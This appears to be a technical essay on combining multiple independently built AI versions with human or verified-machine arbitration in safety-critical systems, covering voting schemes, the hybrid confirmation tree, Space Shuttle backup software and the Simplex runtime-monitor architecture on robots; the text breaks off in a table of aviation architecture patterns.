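# Combining decision hybridisation with N-version redundancy in human-supervised AI systems

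## The two approaches and why engineers combine them

N-version redundancy means running several separately built systems on the same case and comparing or voting on their outputs. Decision hybridisation means combining different kinds of decision makers, such as a person and an AI, or a learned model and a rule-based one, to reach one decision. Engineers of safety-critical systems can combine the two by having several AI systems make the same decision and a simple component compare the results. When the results differ, the decision goes to a person or to a simpler machine that engineers can verify more thoroughly.

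A driverless train might have a forward-facing camera and three models, each built by a different team to classify the track ahead as clear or blocked. Each model is a *version*. Suppose one frame shows a dark shape low between the rails, and two versions output "clear" while the third outputs "blocked". A component called the *voter* compares the outputs and applies a fixed rule. Under a majority rule, the train would carry on. Under a different rule, any disagreement would start the brakes and send the frame to a supervisor in a control room. The frame is then a *disputed case*, sending it to the supervisor is *escalation*, and the supervisor is the *arbiter*, who decides when the voter cannot, or who may overrule it. She watches the last few seconds of video, recognises a fallen branch, and confirms the stop. At 100 km/h the train covers about 28 metres a second, so braking has to start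 before she answers.

Because of the branch, this frame is a *demand*, a case in which the system must act correctly to prevent harm. Two versions failed on it together, a *coincident failure*, and a person looked at it only because the third version's output differed. If that version had also output "clear", this would have been a *silent failure*, in which all versions agree on a wrong output, so nothing reaches the arbiter.

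### From triplicated hardware to N-version programming

The voting half of this arrangement is older than AI. John von Neumann proposed feeding the outputs of three identical modules into a "majority organ", a circuit that passes on whatever value at least two of them share, and the Czechoslovak computer SAPO used triplication in the 1950s. Engineers call the scheme triple modular redundancy. If each module works with probability $R$, independently of the others, and the voter never fails, the trio gives the right output when all three modules work or when exactly two do:

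$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

With $R = 0.99$, this comes to about 0.9997, so failures drop from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. If the voter works with probability $R_v$, the whole expression is multiplied by $R_v$, which is a good reason to keep the voter simple.

The formula assumes that the copies fail independently. This is roughly true of random hardware faults, since a stray particle that upsets one chip usually does not affect its neighbour. It is not true of design faults, because every copy of a program contains the same mistake and the same input triggers it, so three copies fail on that input exactly as often as one. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a survey from the British defence laboratory Dstl, collects examples. On the Ariane 5 rocket, two inertial reference systems ran the same software on the same hardware. The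 active one shut down on a numeric overflow, but the backup had already shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the launcher was lost. In June 2020, the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet short of the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without anyone observing the problem.

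Copies of a neural network have the same limitation. Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, carry out each multiplication in a network's first layer twice, compare the products, and repeat the operation if they differ. This catches transient arithmetic errors, but in their Python prototype it increased the layer's running time from 302 to 649 seconds. It can't catch a mistake the network has learned, because correct arithmetic will reproduce that mistake every time.

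Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming for software in 1977. Several teams work from one specification without contact with each other, and their programs run side by side while an execution environment compares the results. The specification defines what the programs compute, the points at which they hand over results for comparison, the format of those results, and the response to a mismatch. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the finished product as two or more diverse member units plus the environment that executes them, and includes rules for isolating the teams as part of the method. The founding conjecture was that independent effort would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. This is weaker than the assumption that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 programs contradicted.

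The main alternative is the recovery block, which Brian Randell's group in Newcastle introduced in a 1975 paper, as Randell and Xu (2025) recount in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*. (Both ideas have earlier roots, in proposals by Elmendorf in 1972 and Horning in 1974.) In a chapter with the same title as the 1975 paper, Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, gives the aim as coping with leftover design errors and not merely the occasional hardware malfunction. A recovery block runs one version at a time:

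1. The program saves its state.
2. It runs the first version and applies an *acceptance test* to the output.
3. If the output passes, the program continues.
4. If the output fails, the program restores the saved state and runs the next version, until one passes or none remain.

A standard illustration of recovery blocks computes a square root by Newton's method, then by bisection if the first result fails a test. The test squares the answer and checks that it matches the original number within a small tolerance. In 1985, Anderson and colleagues tried recovery blocks on a more realistic program, a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines written by professional programmers. By Ashmore and colleagues' account, the mechanism dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The program also grew larger, used more memory and ran more slowly.

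The square root example is a somewhat favourable case because squaring a number is much easier than finding its root, so the test is more trustworthy than the program it checks. No comparably simple test exists for whether a track is clear. A program that could reliably check the answer would itself be an obstacle detector, and therefore another version. This is a large part of why comparing versions is attractive for perception tasks, where designers can seldom specify what a correct output looks like.

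Aircraft makers have used diverse versions for decades, though with less confidence in them than one might expect. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with two dissimilar types of flight control computer. Each type has a control channel and a monitoring channel, making four different pieces of software in all. If a computer's two channels disagree by more than a threshold for long enough, the system isolates that computer and another takes over. Airbus treated the dissimilarity as an extra precaution and did not relax its software quality requirements because of it. The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each containing three lanes with different processors and compilers, and uses the median of the computers' outputs. Most of its diversity is in the hardware. On the predecessor project, the separate software teams had asked so many questions about the requirements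 that Boeing considered their independence beyond repair. Ashmore and colleagues note that neither manufacturer made a specific claim about how well design diversity works, and they conclude that nobody should rely on it as a protection.

### What "hybridisation" means

Decision hybridisation is not a standard phrase, and three neighbouring uses of "hybrid" invite confusion with it.

Hybrid human-AI decision-making is the most common of these. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, survey the field and sort systems by how closely they integrate the person and the machine. In *human overseeing* the machine makes a prediction and the person accepts or rejects it. The survey writes the overseer as a function

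$$\rho_H: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}_M \times \mathcal{Z} \to \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ holds the inputs, $\mathcal{Y}_M$ the machine's outputs and $\mathcal{Z}$ the person's own expertise. Much of the case for having a person there sits in $\mathcal{Z}$: the train supervisor may know that a maintenance crew is out on that stretch tonight, which no camera frame contains. In *Learn to Abstain* an additional machine step, the orchestrator, assigns each case either to the machine or to the person, and whichever receives it decides alone. In *Learn Together* the two show and correct each other's reasoning over several rounds before they settle on a prediction.

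Doran and Veljanovska use "AI-hybridization" to mean combining data-driven AI with knowledge-driven AI, which need not involve a person. They apply the term to the system in *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions* (Paardekooper, Comi and colleagues, 2021). In this system, a neural network predicts whether another road user is about to cut in ahead of the car. A knowledge graph, which is a structured description of the traffic situation, is used with logic rules to estimate whether that prediction is reliable now and for the next two seconds. The estimate draws on domain knowledge about what is important in the scene and on a measure of uncertainty based on the observations and the training data. The team tested the system on two scenarios. One was well within the training data, and the other included a motorcycle, which the training data lacked. In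 the motorcycle scenario, the rules correctly classified the network's prediction as unreliable. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but two scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would miss a bad prediction or reject a good one.

The third use comes from distributed computing. Veríssimo's *Travelling through Wormholes* describes "architectural hybridisation" as building one system from parts with different guarantees. Most of the computing happens in a large "payload" system, where the designer assumes that messages may take any length of time and components may misbehave in arbitrary ways. A small "wormhole" has much stronger guarantees, and the payload can reach it only through well-defined gateways. Veríssimo's prototype, the Timely Computing Base, executes actions on time, measures durations and detects missed deadlines. On the train, such a component could guarantee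 that the brakes come on if no agreed output arrives within, say, half a second, but it could not detect a branch on the line.

Decision hybridisation, as defined earlier, includes both human-AI decision-making and AI-hybridization, because each combines different kinds of decision maker to reach one decision. Architectural hybridisation concerns which parts of a system should be trusted. It affects how engineers build the voter and its safe default, and a design can use it without any hybrid decision.

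### What each approach lacks alone

A vote cannot detect an error that all the versions share. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of an incorrect requirement, which separate teams will all implement faithfully. Learned models might share an error because they were trained on the same data, in which someone wrongly labelled a certain kind of debris as harmless, or because a single camera with a dirty lens feeds all three models.

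One person checking one AI has a different problem. She may be able to recognise the branch if she looks closely, but she can't look closely at every frame, and nothing independent of the model tells her which frames need it. The model's own confidence score is weak evidence of a mistake. Comi, Grappiolo and colleagues (2021) point out in slides for *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions* that deep networks tend towards overconfidence, especially in classification, and have no means of assessing their own competence in a given situation. Disagreement with a separately built version is better evidence, to the extent that the versions fail on different cases.

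Combining the two approaches reduces the number of ways an error can cause harm without review. With three versions, each either right or wrong on a given frame, there are eight possible patterns. If there are only two possible outputs, a majority vote is right in the four patterns with at most one error and wrong in the other four. A voter that escalates every disagreement settles only the two unanimous patterns itself and sends the other six to the arbiter, so an error can cause harm without review only when all three versions are wrong.

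In three of the six escalated patterns, the majority was already right, so the arbiter spends time on a case that voting would have settled correctly, and she may get it wrong. If the versions are individually accurate, single errors will usually far outnumber double ones, so most of the cases that reach her will be of this kind. Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed branch is than an unnecessary stop, and on how well she can tell when a stop is needed.

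### Three jobs for the supervisor

"Human supervision" can mean quite different jobs, and they differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

In human overseeing, as Punzi and colleagues use the term, a person approves each decision, and the machine's output has no effect until she accepts it. On the train, a supervisor would have to confirm every "clear" before the train moved on, which is impractical at 100 km/h, but a doctor reading a scan can work this way. Because the person approving decisions reviews unanimous outputs too, she has a chance of catching a silent failure. That chance shrinks as the number of cases grows, and with automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

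A monitor watches a system that acts without her and steps in when she thinks she should. If she does nothing, the machine's decision stands. The driver of a partly automated car is a familiar example. The reliability estimate of Paardekooper and colleagues is partly meant to warn that driver that she, or a separate safety system, will soon have to take over. It covers the next two seconds, in which the train in the earlier example would travel about 56 metres. A monitor can in principle also notice a silent failure, but she has to pick it out herself from a continuous stream of behaviour, nearly all of it normal.

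The supervisor in the control room does neither of these jobs and sees only escalated cases. If she does not answer, the voter's preset default stays in force and the train keeps braking. Learn to Abstain describes a similar arrangement, with two differences. Its orchestrator chooses between one machine and one person, whereas the voter checks several machines' outputs for disagreement. Its person also decides independently of the machine, whereas an arbiter may see what each version produced. Escalation lets the supervisor concentrate on a small share of the traffic, but she never sees the frames that all three versions label "clear", including any that contain a branch.

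## Architectures in which a person settles disagreements

Engineers can send the supervisor only the disputed frames, give her a vote, bring in a second person to break ties, or show her every frame with a warning on the disputed ones. The choice determines which errors people can notice and how much skilled attention the system requires.

To compare these arrangements, we assume that every judge, human or machine, is right on 80% of cases, independently of the others, and that there are only two possible answers. Real judges tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the figures below make every design look better than it would in practice.

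### Versions vote and disputed cases go to a person

On the driverless train, the voter releases the versions' output if they all agree. Otherwise, it applies a safe default until the human arbiter decides.

Three independent versions that are each right 80% of the time agree on 52% of cases (all right on 51.2% and all wrong on 0.8%), so the other 48% go to the arbiter. If she is also right on 80% of those, the system is right on 89.6% of all cases, the same as a majority vote of the three versions without an arbiter. When equally accurate, independent versions split two to one, the majority is right as often as a single version is overall. The arbiter therefore improves on the vote only if her accuracy on the disputed cases is higher than a single version's overall accuracy. It may well be, if she has information that the versions lack.

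This design catches errors in one or two of the three versions, provided the arbiter then decides correctly, but it misses silent failures, in which all three versions give the same wrong answer. The arbiter's workload depends on how often the versions disagree, and it falls quickly as they become more accurate. When each version is 99% accurate, about 3 cases in 100 reach the arbiter.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes two designs of this kind in its Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, a collection of reusable solutions for developers. In one, *Homogeneous Redundancy*, engineers run identical AI components side by side, such as two brake controllers, and accept a result only if the components agree. The user or operator can review the rest. CSIRO lists extra running cost and delay as drawbacks, and says the pattern protects against both faulty hardware and harmful decisions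 by AI components. Protection against faulty hardware is plausible, but protection against harmful decisions is doubtful because identical models share their learned mistakes.

CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker* is closer to N-version redundancy, because different models perform the same task. The designer can take the majority output, accept only identical outputs, or have an operator review the outputs and make the final decision. Neither pattern specifies what the system should do while the operator decides, which matters a great deal on a moving train.

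Both patterns are design advice. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws its patterns from a review of 205 academic items and 69 items from companies, governments and other practitioners. The team did not build the designs and measure how often they failed. The "known uses" listed with the patterns don't provide that evidence either. They include a Tesla computer whose two chips must agree, Waymo's duplicate brakes and steering, and scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library that can combine models. None describes an operator settling disagreements.

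### The person casts one of the votes

In this design, two versions and a person judge the same case separately, and the voter outputs the majority answer. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is again right in 89.6% of cases. The vote corrects an error made by only one of the three, even if that one is the person, which is an advantage over giving the person the final decision.

When a person and two versions decide by majority vote, her vote affects the result only if the versions disagree, because two matching versions outvote her. The designer could therefore consult her only when they disagree, and every decision would be the same. Two versions that are each 80% accurate and err independently disagree on 32% of cases, so she would review only those instead of every case. The only loss would be a record of the cases where she disagreed with both versions, which engineers could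 search for silent failures.

Having the person judge every case makes more sense if her vote can count for more than a single machine's. One option is to weight each vote by the judge's past performance. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites two published methods for doing this, a Bayesian model and a weighted ensemble, and notes that both need substantial training data.

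Another option is to let any single vote trigger the safe action, so that one "blocked" vote stops the train. The train then fails to stop for a branch only when both versions and the person miss it, which happens for 0.8% of branches if each judge is right 80% of the time. On a clear track, the train stops needlessly in 48.8% of cases, because at least one judge is wrong. Real judges would be much more accurate on a clear track, but the trade-off between missed branches and needless stops remains at any level of accuracy. Economists of organisations, following Sah and Stiglitz, call a body in which one approval is enough a *polyarchy* and one in which everyone must approve a *hierarchy*.

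Whichever rule the voter applies, the person must answer before she sees the machines' outputs, or her vote will partly reflect theirs. She must also keep up with every case, which rules the design out for a train travelling at 100 km/h. If she watches the same camera feed as the machines, a dirty lens may cause them all to err together.

### A second person breaks the tie between a person and an AI

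Berger and colleagues call their version of this design the *hybrid confirmation tree*. It uses one AI model and either one or two people:

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case, and her answer is final.

Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_M$ the probability that the AI is right. The final answer is correct if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is too. With independent judges, the accuracy of the tree is

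$$A_{\text{tree}} = p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

At 80% each, this is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.896. The first person judges every case and the second judges only those on which the first person and the AI differ, so the expected number of people per case is

$$C_{\text{tree}} = 2 - \left[p_H p_M + (1-p_H)(1-p_M)\right]$$

which comes to 2 − 0.68 = 1.32. Three people voting by majority, with the third consulted only if the first two differ, are also right 89.6% of the time but need 2.32 people per case. Replacing one of them with an equally good AI saves a whole person on every case, or 43% of the human effort.

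The tree is still wrong on 10.4% of cases. In 4% of all cases, the first person and the AI make the same mistake, so the second person never sees the case. In the other 6.4%, she sees the case and decides wrongly.

Subtracting the accuracy of the human majority from that of the tree gives a simple result:

$$A_{\text{tree}} - A_{\text{majority}} = 2p_H(1-p_H)(p_M - p_H)$$

The tree therefore matches a majority of three people when the AI is as accurate as one person, beats it when the AI is more accurate, and does worse when the AI is less accurate. By the same formulas, the tree beats the AI working alone when $p_M$ is below $p_H^2/(p_H^2 + (1-p_H)^2)$. If each person is right 80% of the time, this limit is about 94%, so with an AI between 80% and 94% accurate, the tree is more accurate than either the AI alone or the human majority.

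That window narrows when judges make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues model this by having the AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer with some probability and otherwise judge alone. They measure the dependence with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If every judge is still right 80% of the time but $\kappa$ is 0.5 between the first person and each of the others, the tree's accuracy is only 82.4% by their formulas. The first person and the AI share a mistake on 12% of cases, compared with 4% if they judged independently. They also disagree less, so the second person sees only 16% of cases, which makes the tree look cheaper to run even though it is less reliable.

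Whether the tree beats a human majority depends on which judges make similar mistakes. If people make the same mistakes as each other but different ones from the AI, the tree can beat the human majority even when the AI is slightly less accurate than a person. If the AI's answers closely track people's, the region where the tree beats both alternatives disappears. The model probably understates the risk that the AI and the second person are both wrong when the first person is right, because it links them only through the first person's answer. For example, a blurred image could easily mislead both of them while the first person happens to get it right.

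Berger and colleagues then reanalysed six published datasets in which people had judged cases with known answers. They used an existing model for three of the datasets and trained their own for the other three. For each case, they took every ordered pair of people, put the machine's answer between the two people's answers, and recorded what the tree would have decided.

| Task | Cases | People | Machine | Gain over a three-person majority (percentage points) |
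|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Neural network | 10.4 |
| Melanoma, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Neural network | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Neural network | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Logistic regression | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical events (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 52 | 111 online participants | Time-series model | 10.4 |
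| Geopolitical events (ForecastBench) | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tree beat the human majority in all six datasets while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even beat majorities of 15 people. Berger and colleagues set the machine's decision threshold to maximise the tree's accuracy, which could have biased the results, but the differences remained when they chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another.

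The threshold also lets designers trade missed positives against false alarms. A lower setting makes the machine label more cases positive, so the system misses fewer melanomas but flags more harmless moles. At the lowest setting, the system labels a case positive if either person does, and at the highest, only if both do. In every dataset, at least one setting produced both fewer missed positives and fewer false alarms than the human majority.

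In all six datasets, though, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than a person. The formulas predict this from the correlations Berger and colleagues measured. On accuracy alone, the results favour leaving the people out. Berger and colleagues argue for keeping them because the tree ensures that at least one person has approved each decision, which helps with accountability and public trust, and because AI systems sometimes fail in unexpected ways. The last reason is the strongest for a safety-critical system, but the reanalysis hardly tests it, because most of the cases were of a kind the machines could handle well.

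There are two further reasons for caution. Only the dermatologists were professionals working in their own field, and everyone in the data judged without knowing that another judge had disagreed. A real tiebreaker would know that every case she saw was disputed, which might make her more careful or make her lean towards whichever answer seems safer.

The tree needs at least one person per case, so it suits work in which someone already examines all of them. Berger and colleagues suggest mammography, where European guidelines recommend two independent readers. Their tree has only one AI, but a designer could replace it with several versions and consult the second person whenever any version disagrees with the first person. No dataset in the reanalysis covers that arrangement.

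### The person sees every case, with disagreement as a warning

In this design, the versions run first and the voter marks each case as agreed or disputed. A person then examines each case with its mark, and perhaps the individual outputs, and makes every decision. This amounts to human overseeing with an added warning when the versions disagree, and it is one way to read the operator's role in CSIRO's multi-model pattern.

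In principle, she can therefore catch a silent failure, but she may learn from the marks to trust unmarked cases. With three independent versions that are each 80% accurate, only about one unmarked case in 65 is wrong. More accurate versions make these errors far rarer, and after a few thousand uneventful cases she has little reason to look hard at the next one. She might then miss an error that she would have found without the marks.

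One person looks at each case, but she need not spend the same time on all of them. Any time saved comes from looking more briefly at unmarked cases, which makes the check for silent failures less thorough because only unmarked cases can contain them.

Research on AI advice gives some reason to worry about this. Berger and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed bad advice from an AI and rejected good advice, and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human-AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two alone. These findings are about AI advice in general, so they apply only indirectly to a warning that several versions disagree. One countermeasure is to have the person record her own answer before the mark appears and then let her revise it. Her first answer is then independent, as a vote would be, but she has to examine every case properly, so the time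 saving is lost.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

*Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems* (Ali, Thinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that combinations of people and AI are still little used in safety-critical work such as air traffic management. The Space Shuttle is an older precedent, though it had no learned components. Its crew could replace the software flying the vehicle with a separately written program, and might have had only seconds to do so.

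The Shuttle's controls worked entirely through its computers. During critical phases of flight, four of the five on board ran identical primary software. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that voting required three computers, so the fourth allowed voting to continue after one had failed. Like any set of copies, the four gave no protection against a bug in their shared software, and testing could not rule one out. In *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, Humphrey and Price estimated that checking every combination of branches in the primary program, which took up more than 400,000 words of memory, would take over 10,000 years of computer time.

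NASA considered building more redundancy into the primary software, or having an isolated team write a complete second version. Humphrey and Price report that engineers thought they had already built in all the redundancy that was practical, and that a full second version would cost too much. NASA chose a smaller backup program for the fifth computer, with enough functions to reach a safe orbit or land. Rockwell wrote it in California, while IBM had written the primary software in Houston. The teams were only partly separated, because both used the same requirements, programming language, compiler and model of computer.

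The testing was not fully independent either. In *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Edward Chevers of NASA recalls that the backup team reused data from tests of the primary software to save money. In one test case the two programs agreed closely and both were wrong. The error would have had little effect on a flight, but it was a silent failure and led the team to do more of its own analysis.

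An early plan for the Shuttle's computers would have switched to a backup automatically. Designers dropped the idea because a software fault could have triggered the switch too soon (Tomayko, 1988, *Computers in Spaceflight*). Instead, the crew decided when to switch and engaged the backup with a button on the commander's or pilot's hand controller.

*Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces* (Erminger and O'Roark, 1987), a training workbook for flight controllers, describes when the Shuttle crew had to engage the backup. Some conditions were fairly clear-cut. The crew had to engage it if all four primary computers stopped, if the four fell out of step and each began operating alone, or if the Shuttle did not begin its scheduled roll after launch. The workbook describes another condition, "loss of control", as a little vague and leaves the commander to decide whether the vehicle is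 still under control. If the trajectory diverged in the first minute and a half of flight, the crew had to engage the backup at once, because NASA believed that nobody could fly the vehicle by hand through the greatest aerodynamic stress. If it diverged later, they could try manual control first.

The crew also had to know whether the backup was fit to take over. The backup tracked the flight by listening to the data that the primary computers collected. If it lost that data, it could only project the Shuttle's position forward without sensor readings, and the flight rules barred its use after 10 seconds in some phases and 45 seconds in others. Erminger and O'Roark call these limits rough estimates. Certain power, display or sensor failures also ruled it out. Once the crew engaged the backup, they could not return to the primary software. Garman writes that NASA trained astronauts to choose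 quickly, although in some ambiguous situations the usual advice was to stay with the primary system.

The clearest example of a crew deciding whether to engage the backup software came in a Space Shuttle simulator on 30 September 1981. The crew were practising an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out when every primary computer froze and a large X appeared on the displays. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that they engaged the backup after 10 seconds and it took over successfully. The same bug had been aboard the Shuttle's first flight that April. With another error, which engineers found in 1984, a crew would have had only four seconds to act after the primary software tried to separate the booster rockets. A third error could leave the Shuttle's control jets without a fuel path, and engaging the backup would not have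 restored it.

No crew had needed the backup in flight when Chevers wrote his account, but it delayed the first launch. About 20 minutes before the planned lift-off on 10 April 1981, the backup could not synchronise with the primary computers. Engineers at first blamed the backup, since the primary software had run perfectly for almost 30 hours. The cause was a timing error in the primary software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing when the first computer started up. The error was not dangerous, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall, given the complexity it added, though almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable having it.

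## Architectures in which a simpler machine arbitrates first

The Space Shuttle crew in the 1981 simulation took 10 seconds to engage the backup software. In that time the driverless train covers about 278 metres. If $v$ is the train's speed, $a$ the rate at which its brakes slow it, and $t$ the delay between a sensor picking up an obstacle and the start of braking, the train needs

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

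metres to stop. At 100 km/h, with brakes that take off 1 metre per second every second, the braking alone takes 386 metres. A machine that reacts in half a second brings the total to 400 metres, while a supervisor who reacts in 10 seconds brings it to 664. The sensors would have to pick up the branch from that much further away, which may be impossible on a bend.

Some machines need decisions faster than a person can make them. In an experiment described below, a motor that balances a pendulum upright needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. As deVadoss and Artzt point out in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), human oversight does not scale to split-second decisions.

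A machine therefore has to act first, and the person reviews its action afterwards. The train's voter already works this way when it starts the brakes before the supervisor answers. That fixed response is enough because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so something has to keep flying it while people work out what went wrong.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 as a way to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts. The *high-performance controller*, nowadays often a neural network, does the job well most of the time, but engineers assume that it can fail at any moment. The *fallback controller* may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. The *safety monitor* applies a switching rule that determines which of the two is in control.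 In each control cycle:

1. Sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still recover the system from that state.
3. If it could, the high-performance controller's command goes to the motors.
4. If the state is too close to the limit, the fallback controller's command goes to the motors instead.
5. The fallback controller keeps control until the system is well inside the safe range.

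In its basic form, the monitor does not check whether the network's command is correct, so it does not need the kind of acceptance test that recovery blocks depend on. But a train that has passed its braking point cannot return to a saved state, so the switch must happen while recovery is still possible.

A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it can bring a system back to its target. Engineers can rarely calculate this region exactly, so they estimate a smaller one that should lie inside it and have the system switch controllers at the edge of the smaller region.

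### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the design on two machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which a motor must keep swinging to hold the rod upright. Its state $x$ consists of four numbers: the angles of the rod and the arm, and the speeds at which they are changing. The fallback was a standard linear controller. The team approximated its region of attraction by an ellipsoid,

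$$x^T P x < 1$$

and chose the matrix $P$ to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The quantity on the left is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. At that point the monitor switches to the fallback, and it returns control to the network only when the value drops below 0.1. The gap matters because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone.

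In the run that Nesti and colleagues describe, a hard push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it further towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and the fallback ran under a separate operating system built for strict deadlines. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept the two systems apart on a single chip. Three members of the team have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available, which leaves almost no time to run a larger network.

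The switching rule checks only the current state. The team acknowledges that one bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. A stricter monitor would predict the next state and check that. The team left out the prediction to save time and computing power, reasoning that the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and the problem never arose in its experiments.

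The other machine was a small rover that drove itself down a corridor about 20 metres long using a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The switching rule used three zones, defined by the distance to the nearest wall or obstacle. The safe controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a human operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

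The team drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the rover stopped before hitting it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR cycle, or 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more but finished the course, because the zones slowed it near the walls.

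These runs show that the mechanism works, but they do not give a failure rate, and two features of the rover weaken the case for it. The network and the monitor both relied on the same LiDAR, so a single sensor fault could corrupt the input to both. The team also kept the side zones small to avoid constant stops in a corridor 2 metres wide, and justified this partly by the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre per second. Protection at the sides therefore depends on a property of the network, which the design is supposed to treat as untrusted.

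### What the fallback costs

The fallback controller limits how much a learned controller can contribute. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The fallback steered towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

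The team simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each, to find the switching rule. The robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path within the region from which it reliably returned. The team subtracted the 0.05 metres that the robot can travel in one control cycle to allow for a single bad command, which the pendulum's monitor ignored. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so the fallback always kept control for at least that long.

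The team then ran each controller 30 times around a simulated square track. It included a network whose training it had deliberately cut short.

| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Under-trained network alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
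| Under-trained network with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept even the bad network within the 1-metre limit, but only just, at 0.936 metres. The analysis had predicted 0.681 metres because the random paths had not included turns as sharp as those on the square track. A switching rule may not work as well in situations that engineers did not consider when they derived it.

On this track, the robot was also no faster with Simplex than with the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. On a gently curving track, it was 9% faster with Simplex. Jäger and colleagues attribute the lost speed to a cautious switching rule and a long minimum stay in fallback mode. Regulated Pure Pursuit, an existing conventional controller, averaged 0.949 metres per second on the square track and stayed within 0.734 metres of the path. Before building a Simplex system, it makes sense to check whether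 a better conventional controller would remove the need for the trained network.

### Adding several versions and a person

In both robots, a single network fills the high-performance role, but several versions and a voter could replace it. On the train, three versions would classify each frame, and the voter would report "clear" only if all three agreed. A separate monitor would take the train's speed and the distance to the nearest object from a rangefinder, and apply the stopping-distance formula. The brakes would come on if the versions disagreed or if the measured distance fell below $d$. The case would then go to the supervisor, who would decide when to release the brakes, much as the rover's operator acknowledges a stop.

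The two triggers catch different errors. A disagreement between the versions can start the brakes while the branch is still far away. The monitor can catch a silent failure because it does not use the versions' outputs, but only if the rangefinder detects the branch. A monitor that only compared the train's speed with the speed limit would miss every such failure.

Engineers must also decide whether the supervisor may overrule the monitor. Allowing this means her mistake can defeat the best-verified part of the system, but without an override a faulty rangefinder can strand the train. One compromise is to let her move the train past the reported obstacle only at walking pace.

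Neither robot experiment tested several versions or measured how well an operator performed. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) consider a design with several learned models behind one monitor. They suggest that smaller models might each be easier to monitor, but that keeping them consistent and synchronised could cancel the benefit.

### Architecture patterns from aviation

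Fenn and colleagues review the standard ways of arranging trusted and untrusted parts in an aircraft and ask what happens when the untrusted part is a neural network. Their *runtime assurance* pattern is the aviation form of Simplex.

| Pattern | How it works | Difficulty with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | One component does the whole job | It must meet every safety requirement by itself |
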